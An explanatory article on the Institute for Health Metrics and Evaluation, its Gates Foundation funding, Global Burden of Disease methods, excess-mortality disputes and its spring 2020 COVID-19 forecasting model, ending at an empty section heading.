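# The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation and its COVID-19 forecasts

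## What is IHME, and who pays for it?

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) is a research institute in Seattle that estimates how many people worldwide die, fall ill and live with disability, and from what causes. It is part of the University of Washington School of Medicine, and the physician and health economist Christopher Murray has directed it since it opened in 2007. Its main work is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a recurring set of estimates of deaths, illness and risk factors by place, age, sex and year. Its researchers also track health spending, evaluate health programmes and forecast future trends. Most people outside the field know IHME for its COVID-19 projections, which the White House coronavirus task force used in 2020.

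IHME is very large for an academic group. It employed 425 people in fiscal 2026, down from 469 the year before, according to GeekWire, a Seattle news site. The University of Washington reports that more than 20,000 outside collaborators in over 150 countries and territories also contribute to the GBD. IHME says that for many countries the study is the only source of comparable figures on causes of death and disease.

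### From Geneva to Seattle

Murray and two colleagues, Alan Lopez and Dean Jamison, produced the first GBD for a 1993 World Bank report, as Tichenor and Sridhar recount in *Metric partnerships* (2020). By 2000 Murray and Lopez were at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva, where they ranked the world's health systems and annoyed the governments that ranked poorly. Their chief supporter there, Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland, left in 2003, and Murray left for Harvard the same year. He planned to start an institute there, but the funding fell through in the summer of 2006, and Paul Ramsey, the dean of medicine at the University of Washington, moved quickly to recruit him.

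The founders wanted independence from both WHO's disease programmes and its member governments. Each programme produced its own figures, which tended to run high, while governments sometimes wanted their countries to look healthier than they were. Murray and Lopez wanted to produce estimates where neither group could influence them, and a private donor offered a way to do it. Tachi Yamada, then head of global health at the Gates Foundation, made the same case to University of Washington Magazine, noting that the institute took no money from the health organisations it evaluated. However, the foundation pays for many of the programmes whose effects appear in IHME's figures.

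### The money

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation gave $105 million to start IHME in 2007, and the University of Washington added $20 million, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Historic gift helps launch global health metrics institute*. The money was meant to last ten years. In 2016 the foundation gave the university another $210 million for the building that now houses IHME. In January 2017 the foundation committed $279 million to IHME over the next decade to run the GBD, track health spending, develop scenarios of future health, and support faculty, students and staff (Gates Foundation, 2017).

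The largest grant, $540.2 million over ten years, came in the summer of 2026 and is the biggest charitable gift the university has ever received. It pays to expand the GBD from roughly 925 locations to nearly 5,000, so that officials can see figures for much smaller areas. It also supports IHME's forecasting and its tracking of health spending worldwide. Payments begin in January 2027, as the 2017 grant runs out.

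This grant appears to nearly double the foundation's support, from about $28 million a year to $54 million. Yet IHME told GeekWire that the grant keeps it at a "steady state", and it plans no significant hiring. Both statements can be true because the foundation had also been giving IHME smaller grants. A foundation spokesperson told the journalist Tim Schwab, for his article *Are Bill Gates's Billions Distorting Public Health Data?* in The Nation (December 2020), that the foundation had given IHME $613 million through late 2019, not counting the building. The 2007 and 2017 grants total $384 million, so at least $229 million came from outside those two grants. The $613 million averages roughly $50 million a year since 2007, or somewhat less if it includes 2017 money that the foundation had promised but not yet paid.

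IHME says the foundation now supplies roughly 60% of its budget. The rest comes from federal grants, projects with other countries and other philanthropies. IHME did not give the total in dollars, but if the new grant's $54 million a year made up the whole 60%, the budget would be about $90 million a year. Any further Gates grants would raise that estimate.

Companies also pay IHME, though much less. Schwab reported a three-year, $1.5 million agreement with the oil company Chevron, and contracts since 2014 with drug makers including Merck, Pfizer and Gilead. He found no sign that IHME had disclosed the drug company contracts in its scholarly work.

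Relying on one donor is also a practical risk. The foundation plans to close at the end of 2045, about a decade after the new grant ends. The university's federal research money is shrinking, which could push the foundation's share of IHME's budget back up.

### Does one funder have too much influence?

Critics of this arrangement claim that the foundation alters IHME's results, that it decides what IHME measures, and that its money pushes public bodies out of the work. People often treat these three claims as one, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

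The most serious charge is that the money alters the results, but it is also the charge with the weakest support. Schwab quoted an unnamed former employee as saying that IHME's methods "were often in service of getting the results we wanted", or the story Murray thought the foundation wanted. The article doesn't link that remark to any particular estimate. Through a public records request, Schwab also obtained a funding agreement that gave the foundation approval over executive hires at IHME and oversight of press releases about the work it funded. Those powers give the foundation real influence over staffing and publicity, but they don't amount to a say over IHME's figures.

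Tichenor and Sridhar raise the possibility that the foundation's interest in eradicating malaria influenced IHME's count of malaria deaths for 2010, which was nearly double WHO's. They offer no direct evidence of this, and they attribute part of the gap to a technical difference in how the two organisations classified adult deaths from unexplained fever. It also isn't obvious which number a malaria funder would prefer, since a high count supports spending more and a low one suggests that past spending worked.

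IHME still has a clear conflict of interest when it evaluates the foundation. It has published an estimate that the foundation's vaccination work saved 1.5 million children. Anyone relying on a figure like that should look for a second estimate from a group the foundation does not fund.

There is much better evidence for the charge that the foundation decides what IHME measures, and some of it comes from IHME's own director. In Devex's *Why invest in health evidence?*, an interview marking the institute's tenth anniversary, Murray described Bill Gates as unusually eager for data. The same article describes how the foundation decided early on to use GBD figures to set its priorities. Tichenor and Sridhar report that the foundation required IHME to revise the whole GBD study every year. *In the eye of the beholder*, a 2017 paper on global health estimates, describes IHME's main work as producing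 the standardised, comparable data that the foundation needs to choose its investments. Schwab's unnamed source also said that whole teams could have to drop their other work when charts were requested for Gates's presentations.

None of this is improper in itself, since a funder may buy the research it needs, but it becomes a problem when many other people use that research. In *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) describe a circular arrangement in which the foundation pays for the estimates, uses them to steer its grants and then uses them to judge the results of those grants. The charge has limits, because the GBD covers more than 350 diseases and injuries, and its designers built it partly to draw attention to conditions such as back pain and depression, which disable many people and kill few. The foundation's influence is easier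 to see in the yearly schedule and the insistence on comparing every country than in the list of diseases. A health ministry might have preferred figures that its own staff could trace to local records.

The critics' case on crowding out is strong, but IHME is only part of the cause. Mahajan (2019), in *The IHME in the Shifting Landscape of Global Health Metrics*, connects the institute's rise with the sidelining of international agencies, especially WHO. The public health scholars Shiffman and Shawar (2020), in *Strengthening accountability of the global health metrics enterprise*, describe an "uneven playing field" on which the foundation, IHME and the medical journal *The Lancet*, which publishes the GBD, hold far more power than their critics. They also report a concern that ministries in poorer countries may see a well-equipped foreign institute produce national figures without national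 data and conclude that their own records are not worth the investment. Shiffman and Shawar still regard global health metrics as a public good and use the GBD themselves.

In 2012, the foundation and the university commissioned an outside evaluation, which concluded that IHME's resources had "created an unhealthy imbalance in the field", Schwab reports. Fear of the foundation may also keep critics quiet. A UNICEF official told Mahajan that criticising IHME in public could put the foundation's money for a polio campaign at risk.

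But WHO's troubles began before IHME existed. Colin Mathers, who used to manage health statistics at WHO, traces them in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*. Member states have frozen their regular contributions since the 1980s, and about 80% of WHO's budget now comes from voluntary money, often tied to the donor's purposes. The Gates Foundation was WHO's second-largest contributor when Mathers wrote, so it has influence at both supposed rivals. Public bodies can still refuse IHME's figures. In 2018 a United Nations expert group rejected WHO's attempt to adopt an IHME index of health coverage because the index was too far removed from countries' own data.

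### What IHME and its supporters reply

The university and IHME's *About us* both describe the institute as independent. IHME's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025), a report on health aid that the foundation's core grant paid for, includes a notice attributing the views to the authors. These statements set out a policy, but outsiders have little means of checking whether IHME follows it.

A better argument is that every funder has interests, and those of IHME's funders are less harmful. Mathers reports IHME's position that, as an academic institute, it faces less political pressure than a UN agency. This is plausible because WHO, unlike IHME, answers to the governments of the countries whose health it measures. But Mathers sees a drawback to this freedom, which is that IHME can change its methods drastically from one edition to the next without having to satisfy anyone outside.

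IHME also publishes its results for free, so anyone can compare them with other figures. This is a limited safeguard, because outsiders often cannot get the data behind the results.

IHME's *Governance* describes a board that advises the director, oversees the institute's activities and meets once a year. Its members have included former health ministers, university leaders and investors. Jane Halton, who also chairs the vaccine coalition CEPI, leads the board. Its first chair, Julio Frenk, was a senior fellow at the Gates Foundation when he took the post. A scientific advisory committee also reviews the GBD. A board that meets once a year can question the direction of research, but it can hardly check thousands of estimates. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, points to the network of collaborators as the check on those estimates, but Mathers told Schwab that the network was "window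 dressing" because many scientists joined for the co-authorship.

### Estimates, forecasts and 95% intervals

Nearly everything IHME publishes is an estimate. *Global estimates of country health indicators* (AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan, 2017) reserves the word "data" for measured values, such as an average from a household survey. Researchers construct estimates, usually by combining several sources in a statistical model. They may correct for known errors, such as maternal deaths that clinics fail to report, and may predict values that nobody measured. Those predictions range from filling in the years between two surveys to supplying a figure for a country with no data, which AbouZahr and colleagues call "farcasting".

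In everyday use, an estimate describes the past or present, such as how many people died of malaria in a country last year, while a forecast describes the future, such as how many people will die of a disease next month. The two can come from similar mathematics, but mistakes in a short-term forecast are easier to catch because people can soon compare it with what happened. In a place without death records, there may never be a count to check an estimate of past deaths against, so it can be wrong for years without anyone knowing.

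Because neither kind of number is exact, IHME publishes a range with it, usually a 95% interval. IHME calls this an uncertainty interval, and for forecasts statisticians also call it a prediction interval. If L and U are the lower and upper ends and Y is the true value, the claim is that

P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) = 0.95.

If a forecaster issues many such intervals, about 95 in every 100 should contain the actual outcome. The share that do is called the coverage.

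One miss therefore proves very little. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% interval for tomorrow's deaths in each of the fifty US states, and the errors in different states are unrelated. On an average day, deaths in two or three states should fall outside their intervals. Six or more misses would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, and twenty would mean the intervals were too narrow. Real errors tend to be related, because one model produces all the forecasts and one epidemic drives the deaths, so a fair test needs many days as well as many places.

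The interval also reflects only the uncertainty that the modellers included. If they assume that an epidemic will follow one curve and it follows another, the range can be narrow and entirely wrong. A range can also be too wide to be useful. An interval from zero to a million deaths would almost always contain the true number, but it would not help hospitals plan. A good forecaster makes the intervals as narrow as possible while still capturing about 95% of outcomes.

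## How does the Global Burden of Disease study produce its numbers, and do they hold up?

Most deaths in the world leave no usable record of their cause. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that about 61 million people died in 2023. Countries gave WHO a cause for around 21 million of these deaths. After WHO set aside vague or coarsely coded entries, about 12 million remained, or one death in five. The gap is widest in poor countries, where many people die at home and no doctor writes a certificate.

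The GBD fills these gaps with statistical models. It publishes figures for every country in the same format, whether or not that country collected the data, so a reader can't easily tell a well-measured number from a guess.

### The DALY

A count of deaths misses illnesses that disable people without killing them. The GBD therefore adds early death and illness together in one unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which stands for one lost year of healthy life:

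DALYs = years of life lost (YLL) + years lived with disability (YLD).

Researchers calculate years of life lost (YLL) by adding up how much longer each person who died could have expected to live at their age, using one standard table for the whole world. They calculate years lived with disability (YLD) by multiplying the number of people living with a condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

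Here is an example with invented numbers. In one year, a disease kills 10 people in a town, all aged 60. Life expectancy at 60 in the standard table is another 30 years, so the deaths add up to 300 YLL. Another 200 people live with the disease all year, at a disability weight of 0.1, which adds 20 YLD. The total is 320 DALYs, nearly all of it from the ten deaths.

The GBD's disability weights come from surveys in which the public judges which of two imaginary people is healthier. Other choices are value judgments. Early versions of the GBD gave extra weight to years lived in young adulthood and counted future years for less than present ones, but GBD 2010 dropped both practices.

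### From patchy records to a full set of estimates

GBD researchers start by collecting whatever evidence exists. For total deaths, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 24,025 data sources. Death registers are the best of these, although researchers have to correct many of them for unrecorded deaths. Where there is no working register, the GBD relies on household surveys in which mothers report their children's births and deaths, and adults report those of their brothers and sisters. These recollections have known biases. For example, the team found that sibling histories undercounted deaths after age 50, so it excluded those ages.

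Data on causes of death need more correction. Many death certificates list "heart failure" or "old age", which describe how someone died but don't identify the underlying disease. Researchers call these entries garbage codes and reassign the deaths to more likely causes. In places without death certificates, they may use verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks the family about the dead person's symptoms.

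Next, GBD 2023 estimates total deaths by age and sex with a new model called OneMod. The model first fits a worldwide relationship between death rates and a few factors that help predict them, including HIV and COVID-19 death rates and an index of income, schooling and fertility. It then adjusts for trends in each large region, and after that for each country's own data. Finally, it smooths the results across ages and years. Estimates for a country with good death records stay close to those records, while a country with almost no data gets roughly what its income, schooling and disease levels would predict, adjusted towards its neighbours.

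For most individual causes of death, the GBD uses the Cause of Death Ensemble model (CODEm). CODEm builds many candidate models from different sets of covariates, withholds part of the data, and tests how well each model predicts it. Models that predict better get more weight in the final average. This is a sensible way to choose between models, but it can only test them where data exist.

The GBD uses a different tool, a disease model called DisMod-MR, to estimate illness, because surveys of the same disease often contradict one another. They may also measure different things, such as how many people have the disease or how many develop it each year. DisMod-MR estimates rates of onset, recovery and death that are consistent with one another at every age. If 1,000 people a year develop a condition that lasts five years, about 5,000 should have it at any time, so a survey that finds 20,000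 is inconsistent with those figures. Where a country has no surveys, DisMod-MR uses data from the surrounding region and covariates.

Since researchers model the causes separately, the results rarely add up to total deaths. Suppose a country had 10,000 deaths and the cause models produced 12,500. The GBD would scale every cause down by a fifth. This stops two disease programmes from claiming the same death, a problem the founders had complained about in the older figures. But an error in the total, or in the estimate for one large cause, then affects the estimates for all causes.

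Finally, the GBD attributes deaths to risk factors such as smoking or high blood pressure. In the simplest case, if a share *p* of people are exposed and exposure multiplies their risk of death by *RR*, the fraction of deaths due to the exposure is

*p*(*RR* − 1) / [1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)].

If half the population is exposed and exposure doubles the risk, the GBD attributes one third of the disease to the exposure. For exposures that vary by degree, such as diet, it compares actual intake with the intake it judges safest. The result depends heavily on that judgement, and on whether the exposure causes the disease.

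### What GBD 2023 found

The first GBD, in 1993, covered 107 categories of disease and injury in eight regions (Naghavi, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *Global burden of 288 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition*). GBD 2023, which *The Lancet* published in October 2025, covers 204 countries and territories. Its main papers are on total deaths (Schumacher and colleagues), causes of death (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*), and diseases, injuries and risk factors (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*). GBD 2023 appears to be the newest full round, since *Causes of death across the life course* (Li, Charalampous and colleagues, 2026) still used it in September 2026.

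Schumacher and colleagues estimate that life expectancy in 2023 was 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men, about the same as before the pandemic. Heart disease and stroke were again the leading causes of death, and COVID-19 fell from first in 2021 to twentieth. According to a *Lancet* press release carried by Scimex, a science news service, tackling risk factors could prevent nearly half of all death and disability. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every risk factor is causal and that everyone could reach the ideal level.

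The round also revised estimates for earlier years. In sub-Saharan Africa, the new death rates for children aged 5 to 14 were on average 87% higher than those in GBD 2021 for the same years. Rates for women aged 15 to 29 were 61% higher, and rates for people over 50 were 13% lower. The earlier model took its age patterns from countries with good records, and African populations turned out not to follow them. IHME deserves credit for finding and reporting this, but anyone who used GBD 2021 to plan services for African schoolchildren was relying on death rates only a little over half as high as the current ones.

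### Malaria and red meat

The gap between IHME's and WHO's estimates of malaria deaths in 2010 shows how much can depend on one step, classifying the causes of death. IHME estimated 1.24 million deaths, with a 95% interval from 929,000 to 1.69 million. WHO estimated 655,000, with a range of 537,000 to 907,000. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one was too narrow.

Much of the gap between IHME's and WHO's malaria estimates came from people aged five and over in Africa, among whom IHME estimated 435,000 deaths. The conventional view was that people who survive childhood in a malarial area become largely immune. IHME had relied partly on verbal autopsies, which can't reliably distinguish malaria from other fevers. It later moved towards WHO's lower numbers. IHME first estimated 1.8 million deaths for 2004, the peak year, and GBD 2013 cut that to 1.2 million. This doesn't prove WHO right,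 since nobody has an actual count of the deaths.

The red meat dispute concerns the last step, risk attribution. GBD 2017 attributed about 25,000 deaths a year to eating red meat, and GBD 2019 attributed 896,000. The estimate rose mainly because the GBD team had lowered the safest intake from about 23 grams a day to zero and had linked red meat to more diseases, including heart disease and stroke. In *The Lancet* in 2022, Stanton and colleagues asked what evidence justified the change, and the GBD team indicated in its reply that it would revisit the zero in later rounds.

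IHME's own research later weakened the case for the higher figure. Lescinsky and colleagues, in a 2022 review for *Nature Medicine*, found only weak evidence linking unprocessed red meat to heart disease, diabetes and two cancers, and no evidence of a link to stroke. The critics were right on the main point. A 95% interval around 896,000 is of little use if changing one assumption can move the estimate by a factor of 36.

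### How many people died in the pandemic?

Both of those disputes involve quantities that nobody can count directly. Excess deaths are a better test, because many countries do count all their deaths, so outsiders can check the work. The definition is simple:

excess deaths = observed deaths − deaths expected without the pandemic.

Excess mortality includes people who died of undiagnosed COVID-19 and people who died because hospitals were full. It also subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as those in road accidents. The hard parts are estimating how many deaths would have occurred without the pandemic and filling in figures for countries that publish no death counts.

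*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) presented IHME's estimate of 18.2 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a 95% interval of 17.1 to 19.6 million. That was three times the 5.94 million deaths that countries had reported as COVID-19. In May 2022, WHO estimated 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million (Global Issues, *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19*, 2022), which again did not overlap with IHME's.

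#### How the methods differ

IHME had weekly or monthly death counts for 74 countries and territories, and for some states and provinces elsewhere. It estimated expected deaths with a weighted average of six models. Four fitted flexible curves to past deaths and extended them into 2020 and 2021, differing only in how closely the curves followed the last months before the pandemic. The fifth used fixed effects for each week and year, and the sixth used the 2019 deaths as the expected deaths. IHME based the weights on how well each model had predicted deaths in a single year, from March 2019 to February 2020, and used the same weights everywhere.

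It then related excess death rates to 15 covariates, including past infections, reported COVID-19 deaths, smoking and the share of people over 75, and used the result to estimate excess deaths over the whole two years in all 191 countries and territories. WHO's team relied more directly on the counts. It used a model to predict deaths where the reported data were incomplete (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022, *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*).

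Tajikistan, which has poor data, reported 254 COVID-19 deaths, while IHME estimated 29,400 excess deaths there. IHME gave Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Central Asia as a whole the same excess death rate, 160.6 per 100,000, with the same 95% interval of 155.0 to 166.8. A regional average may be the best available guess for both countries, but the interval is far too narrow for a guess. Austria's interval is almost twice as wide, even though its death records are among the best in the world.

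IHME tested its model by leaving out one place at a time and predicting it from the rest. Wang and colleagues report a mean relative error of 0.85% and call the model precise, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in a mean error. The same test gave a root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a miss, of 0.00072. If that is a rate per person, as it seems to be, the model typically missed by about 72 deaths per 100,000, compared with a global average of 120.

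#### What critics found in countries with good records

The economist Ariel Karlinsky had been checking IHME's pandemic figures since 2021. He and the data scientist Dmitry Kobak built the World Mortality Dataset, a collection of countries' own death counts, and described it in the journal *eLife*. In *IHME critique*, Karlinsky wrote that IHME's early estimate for the United States was 900,000 excess deaths, while estimates from the dataset and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were both near 605,000. He also complained that IHME presented countries with and without real data in the same way.

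The most damaging evidence comes from Japan, where Wang and colleagues estimated 111,000 excess deaths. In *Conflicting COVID-19 excess mortality estimates*, Schöley, Karlinsky and colleagues (2023) subtracted that estimate from the 2,836,833 deaths Japan recorded in 2020 and 2021, which showed that IHME must have expected 2,725,833. That is 0.9% fewer than Japan recorded in 2018 and 2019. But Japan is ageing, and its deaths had risen every year for two decades, by between 1.5% and 7.3% over each two-year period.

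With even the slowest of those increases, expected deaths would be about 2.79 million and the excess about 45,000, less than half of IHME's figure. *The Economist*'s model gave an excess of 12,000, and the World Mortality Dataset gave minus 13,100. All three figures are below IHME's 95% interval of 103,000 to 116,000. Schöley and colleagues found similar problems in Germany, Spain, Denmark and several other countries, and concluded that nobody should use the estimates to evaluate policy.

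Two of the letter's four signatories had built one of the rival datasets, but its argument about Japan needs only the official death counts and subtraction. The problem probably lies in the baseline of expected deaths. A flexible curve can project a lasting decline from a few months with unusually few deaths, and assuming the same number of deaths as in 2019 will understate expected deaths in an ageing country. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of curve can have a "sizeable impact" on expected deaths.

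WHO made a related mistake. According to the German Science Media Center, WHO's first estimates gave too much weight to Germany's low death count in 2019, which distorted the German baseline, and WHO corrected them after statisticians objected. *Estimates of excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) says that published figures for the same country often differ because researchers make different subjective choices.

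#### Where the missing three million are

Errors in rich countries can't explain the gap between IHME's and WHO's global totals. Removing all 111,000 of Japan's excess deaths would lower IHME's figure by less than 1%. India doesn't explain it either, since WHO's estimate for India, about 4.7 million, was higher than IHME's 4.07 million.

Much of the difference comes from places with few death records. WHO placed 84% of its excess deaths in South-East Asia, Europe and the Americas, leaving about 2.4 million for its other three regions, which cover most of Africa, the Middle East and the western Pacific. IHME estimated more than 2 million in sub-Saharan Africa alone, and another 664,000 in Pakistan. In another letter titled *Conflicting COVID-19 excess mortality estimates* (2023), Moeti, Makubalo and colleagues called the African figure implausible. It was 14 times the number of reported deaths,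 and they saw no evidence of a toll on that scale. Several of them worked for WHO's Africa office and so had a stake in the matter, but IHME had very few African death counts with which to answer their objection.

IHME has since lowered its estimate of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 to 15.9 million, in the GBD 2021 paper on total deaths, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* (Schumacher, Kyu and colleagues, 2024).

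| Estimate | Excess deaths, 2020–21 (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| IHME, 2022 (Wang and colleagues) | 18.2 | 17.1–19.6 |
| *The Economist* | 18.0 | 12.9–21.0 |
| WHO, May 2022 (Global Issues) | 14.9 | 13.3–16.6 |
| IHME, 2024 (Schumacher and colleagues) | 15.9 | 14.7–17.2 |

The new figure is below IHME's original interval and inside WHO's. Only *The Economist*'s interval contained all four estimates. WHO has also kept revising its numbers and now estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023. Its yearly percentages imply roughly 14 million for the first two years. The remaining gap is smaller than it was in 2022.

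### Can outsiders check the work?

Wang and colleagues put their GBD code and input data online. Schumacher and colleagues say that the GBD's estimates of total deaths are the only ones that comply with GATHER, a set of reporting standards for health estimates. They also describe OneMod as simpler and more transparent than the chain of separate models it replaced, which suggests that the old system was hard even for specialists to follow.

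Publishing code isn't enough to let others reproduce a result. The GBD runs thousands of linked models, some of the data come from governments that restrict their use, and few groups have the staff or computers to repeat the whole process. IHME failed in a simpler way in the Japanese case by publishing its excess deaths without the expected deaths. Critics had to reconstruct the expected deaths, which would have made the problem obvious.

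Correction was also slow. Karlinsky says in *Lancet finally publishes letters shooting down erroneous excess mortality estimates* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that *The Lancet* delayed his group's letter for almost a year, rejected it and then accepted it.

A dispute over access to data had already strained IHME's relations with WHO. WHO staff worked on GBD 2010, but WHO did not acknowledge the results when they came out in 2012, objecting that it could not vouch for figures without full access to the data and methods behind them. IHME and WHO signed an agreement in 2018 to cooperate on the GBD, but they have not merged their work, and WHO is preparing a new edition of its own Global Health Estimates.

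Some researchers think the rivalry has been good for the field. Igor Rudan and Kit Yee Chan argued in *The Lancet* that global health metrics needs competition as well as collaboration. Before IHME existed, UN agencies had little reason to explain their methods, because few people produced alternatives. GATHER, which WHO convened and IHME researchers helped to write, came out of the period of open rivalry. The pandemic estimates also support the argument, since outside criticism exposed errors in both IHME's and WHO's figures and the totals then moved closer together. But competition works best where there are records to check the estimates against. In countries without them, IHME and WHO rely on much of the same limited evidence, so they could agree and both be wrong.

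## How did the spring 2020 COVID-19 model work?

IHME built its COVID-19 model to help the University of Washington's hospitals prepare for a surge of patients. The hospitals had to know when demand would peak and how many beds and ventilators they would need. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that the early results showed the hospitals they had to make room quickly, partly by postponing non-urgent operations. IHME then ran the model for every US state and published the results on 26 March 2020.

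IHME modelled deaths directly because officials counted them more reliably than infections and because hospital demand tends to track deaths. Most epidemic forecasters were using SEIR models, which move people between four states (susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered) and calculate new infections from how often infectious people meet susceptible ones. IHME objected that these models usually assume that everyone mixes at random, and that their results depend heavily on uncertain starting values. Many also relied on confirmed cases, which depended as much on testing as on the virus. The models implied millions of American deaths if behaviour did not change, but Wuhan, the first city to suffer a major outbreak, had closed down and brought new infections close to zero with fewer than 0.5% of its people confirmed as infected.

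This case against SEIR models is weaker than it looks, because a modeller can represent closures by lowering the rate of contact. As Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) pointed out, Imperial College London's much-publicised figure of up to 2.2 million US deaths was for a country that took no measures. IHME had a better practical argument. In March 2020 nobody knew how much American closures would slow the virus, and forecasters could use Wuhan's death curve without having to estimate that effect.

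### The forecast of 26 March

IHME forecast 81,114 US deaths over the next four months, with a 95% interval from 38,242 to 162,106. It expected hospital demand to peak in the second week of April, when the country would be short of about 64,000 beds, including 17,000 in intensive care. It expected daily deaths to drop below 10 between 31 May and 6 June. IHME's press release, *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), said the wave could end in June, "assuming strong social distancing".

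IHME assumed that every state still open would close down within a week, and that all states would stay closed for the rest of the epidemic.

### From a death curve to hospital beds

The model used death rates (deaths divided by population). It counted days in each place from when the cumulative death rate passed 0.31 per million. In a state of three million people, a single death was enough to pass that threshold. Only 27 states had passed it when IHME made the first forecast. For the others, IHME used case counts to estimate when they would.

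IHME assumed that cumulative deaths everywhere follow the same S-shaped curve:

D(t) = (p/2)[1 + erf(α(t − β))].

D(t) is the cumulative death rate on day t, and erf is the error function, a standard function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Three parameters adjust the curve to each place:

- p is the final death rate, which the curve approaches as the epidemic ends.
- β is the day on which daily deaths peak, when half of all the deaths have occurred.
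- α sets the pace, so a larger α gives a steeper rise and an equally steep fall.

*Appendix B* (2020), the technical appendix to IHME's April paper, gives the same formula and shows that daily deaths peak at β. The paper's main text mistakenly describes β as the day when daily deaths are rising fastest.

Most states had too few deaths for IHME to estimate where their curves would end, so it used data from Wuhan, the only place with a nearly complete curve. It gave each state a score based on how long the state had waited to close down after passing the threshold. IHME tracked four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and severely restricting travel. In one version of the score, a day with none of these measures counted as 1, a day with one as 0.67, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. A state that spent six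 days with no measures, six with one and six with two would therefore have a wait of about 12 days. IHME added the time that deaths in Wuhan had kept growing exponentially after the city closed, and scaled the result so that Wuhan scored 1.

The March model averaged versions in which this score affected the timing of the peak (β) with versions in which it affected the final death rate (p). Forecasts for the next few days stayed close to each state's own data, while later ones moved towards the pattern from Wuhan. The score treated any three of the four measures as equivalent to Wuhan's lockdown. Edward Kaplan, an epidemic modeller at Yale, told Nautilus that this part of the forecast scared him, because no American restrictions were as severe as Wuhan's.

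In the last step, IHME used its death forecast to estimate demand for hospital beds. For each forecast death, it simulated a patient who had entered hospital eight or ten days earlier, depending on age. It then added patients who would survive, using the ratio of admissions to deaths at each age in Italy, China and the United States. About a quarter of the simulated patients went to intensive care, and 54% of those needed a ventilator, a share taken from two Chinese studies of 104 patients in total. The number of simulated patients in hospital each day gave the demand for beds. The bed forecast therefore included any error in the death forecast, as well as errors introduced in this step.

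### Why the forecast fell so fast

A simple calculation shows how much the shape of the curve mattered. IHME fitted a curve to each state and added them up, but treating the whole country as one place gives nearly the same answer. Daily deaths are the slope of the S-shaped curve, which is a symmetric bell:

daily deaths = (pα/√π) exp(−α²(t − β)²).

At the peak, this equals pα/√π. With p converted from a rate to 81,114 deaths, and the 2,271 deaths that Nautilus reported for the peak day of 15 April,

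α = 2,271 × √π / 81,114 ≈ 0.0496.

The bell curve's standard deviation is 1/(α√2), or about 14 days. Deaths fall to 10 a day about 47 days after the peak (√(ln 227.1)/α), on 1 June, which is within the range IHME gave.

In a bell curve, deaths fall by a growing percentage after the peak. Daily deaths in this example fall by 38% in the first two weeks, from 2,271 to about 1,400, then by 77% in the next two weeks and 91% in the two after that. In a transmission model with steady distancing and few people yet immune, deaths would fall by roughly the same percentage every two weeks. If that were 38%, they would not drop below 10 a day until the second half of September, and the total would be about 106,000. IHME's forecast of an early end therefore came from the curve it had chosen. It could not have come from US data, because deaths had not started to decline in any state.

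The same steep fall appears in the forecasts for individual states. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built a rival model that used local mobile phone data. UT Austin reported that for 30 April its model predicted 75 deaths in Illinois and 134 in Pennsylvania, while IHME's predicted 2 and 35.

### The main criticisms

The most basic criticism was that the model left out transmission. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, called it "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis" and compared it to Farr's law, an old method that assumes epidemics rise and fall along a normal curve. Because the model did not represent infections, it could not produce a second wave or estimate what would happen if a state closed later or reopened sooner. It also assumed that the same policy would work equally well everywhere.

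Jewell and colleagues also warned that many different curves can fit the early part of an epidemic. For example, a second bell curve with α = 0.04 could peak 13 days after the one above, at about 5,000 deaths a day. From five weeks to three weeks before the first curve's peak, the two differ by at most about 13%, which is within the noise of real death reports. Yet the first curve ends at 81,000 deaths and the second at 221,000. With only early data, the choice between them depends largely on data from Wuhan.

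Aravkin (2020), a mathematician at IHME, wrote that using a fixed shape for the curve made long-term forecasts "feasible and stable" when the data were noisy. He also explained that the model was originally meant to estimate when demand would peak so that hospitals could get equipment in time. Jewell and colleagues thought the model might be reliable for short-term projections, so they disagreed little with IHME about this original use. Problems arose when IHME used the same curve to forecast total deaths and the end of the epidemic.

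Woody and colleagues, of the Texas group, objected that IHME fitted its curve to cumulative deaths as if each day's error were independent. Tuesday's cumulative count includes everyone in Monday's, so if Monday's is 20 deaths too low, Tuesday's starts out 20 too low as well. Treating these counts as separate pieces of evidence overstates how much information the data contain and makes the intervals too narrow. *Appendix B* nearly concedes the point, since it says that errors in daily deaths should be less correlated than errors in cumulative deaths.

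IHME changed how it calculated its uncertainty intervals on 5 April. It fitted the model without the most recent days of data, forecast those days, and based the new intervals on the size of the errors. This was an improvement because it measured the model's errors directly. With 20 days of data, forecasts of daily deaths two weeks ahead were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

However, IHME could test forecasts only up to about a month ahead, so for later dates the new method reused the errors from the longest forecasts tested. The method also accounted only for how much the errors varied, not for their average, so the intervals would not shift upwards if the model consistently forecast too few deaths.

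### How the forecast changed in April

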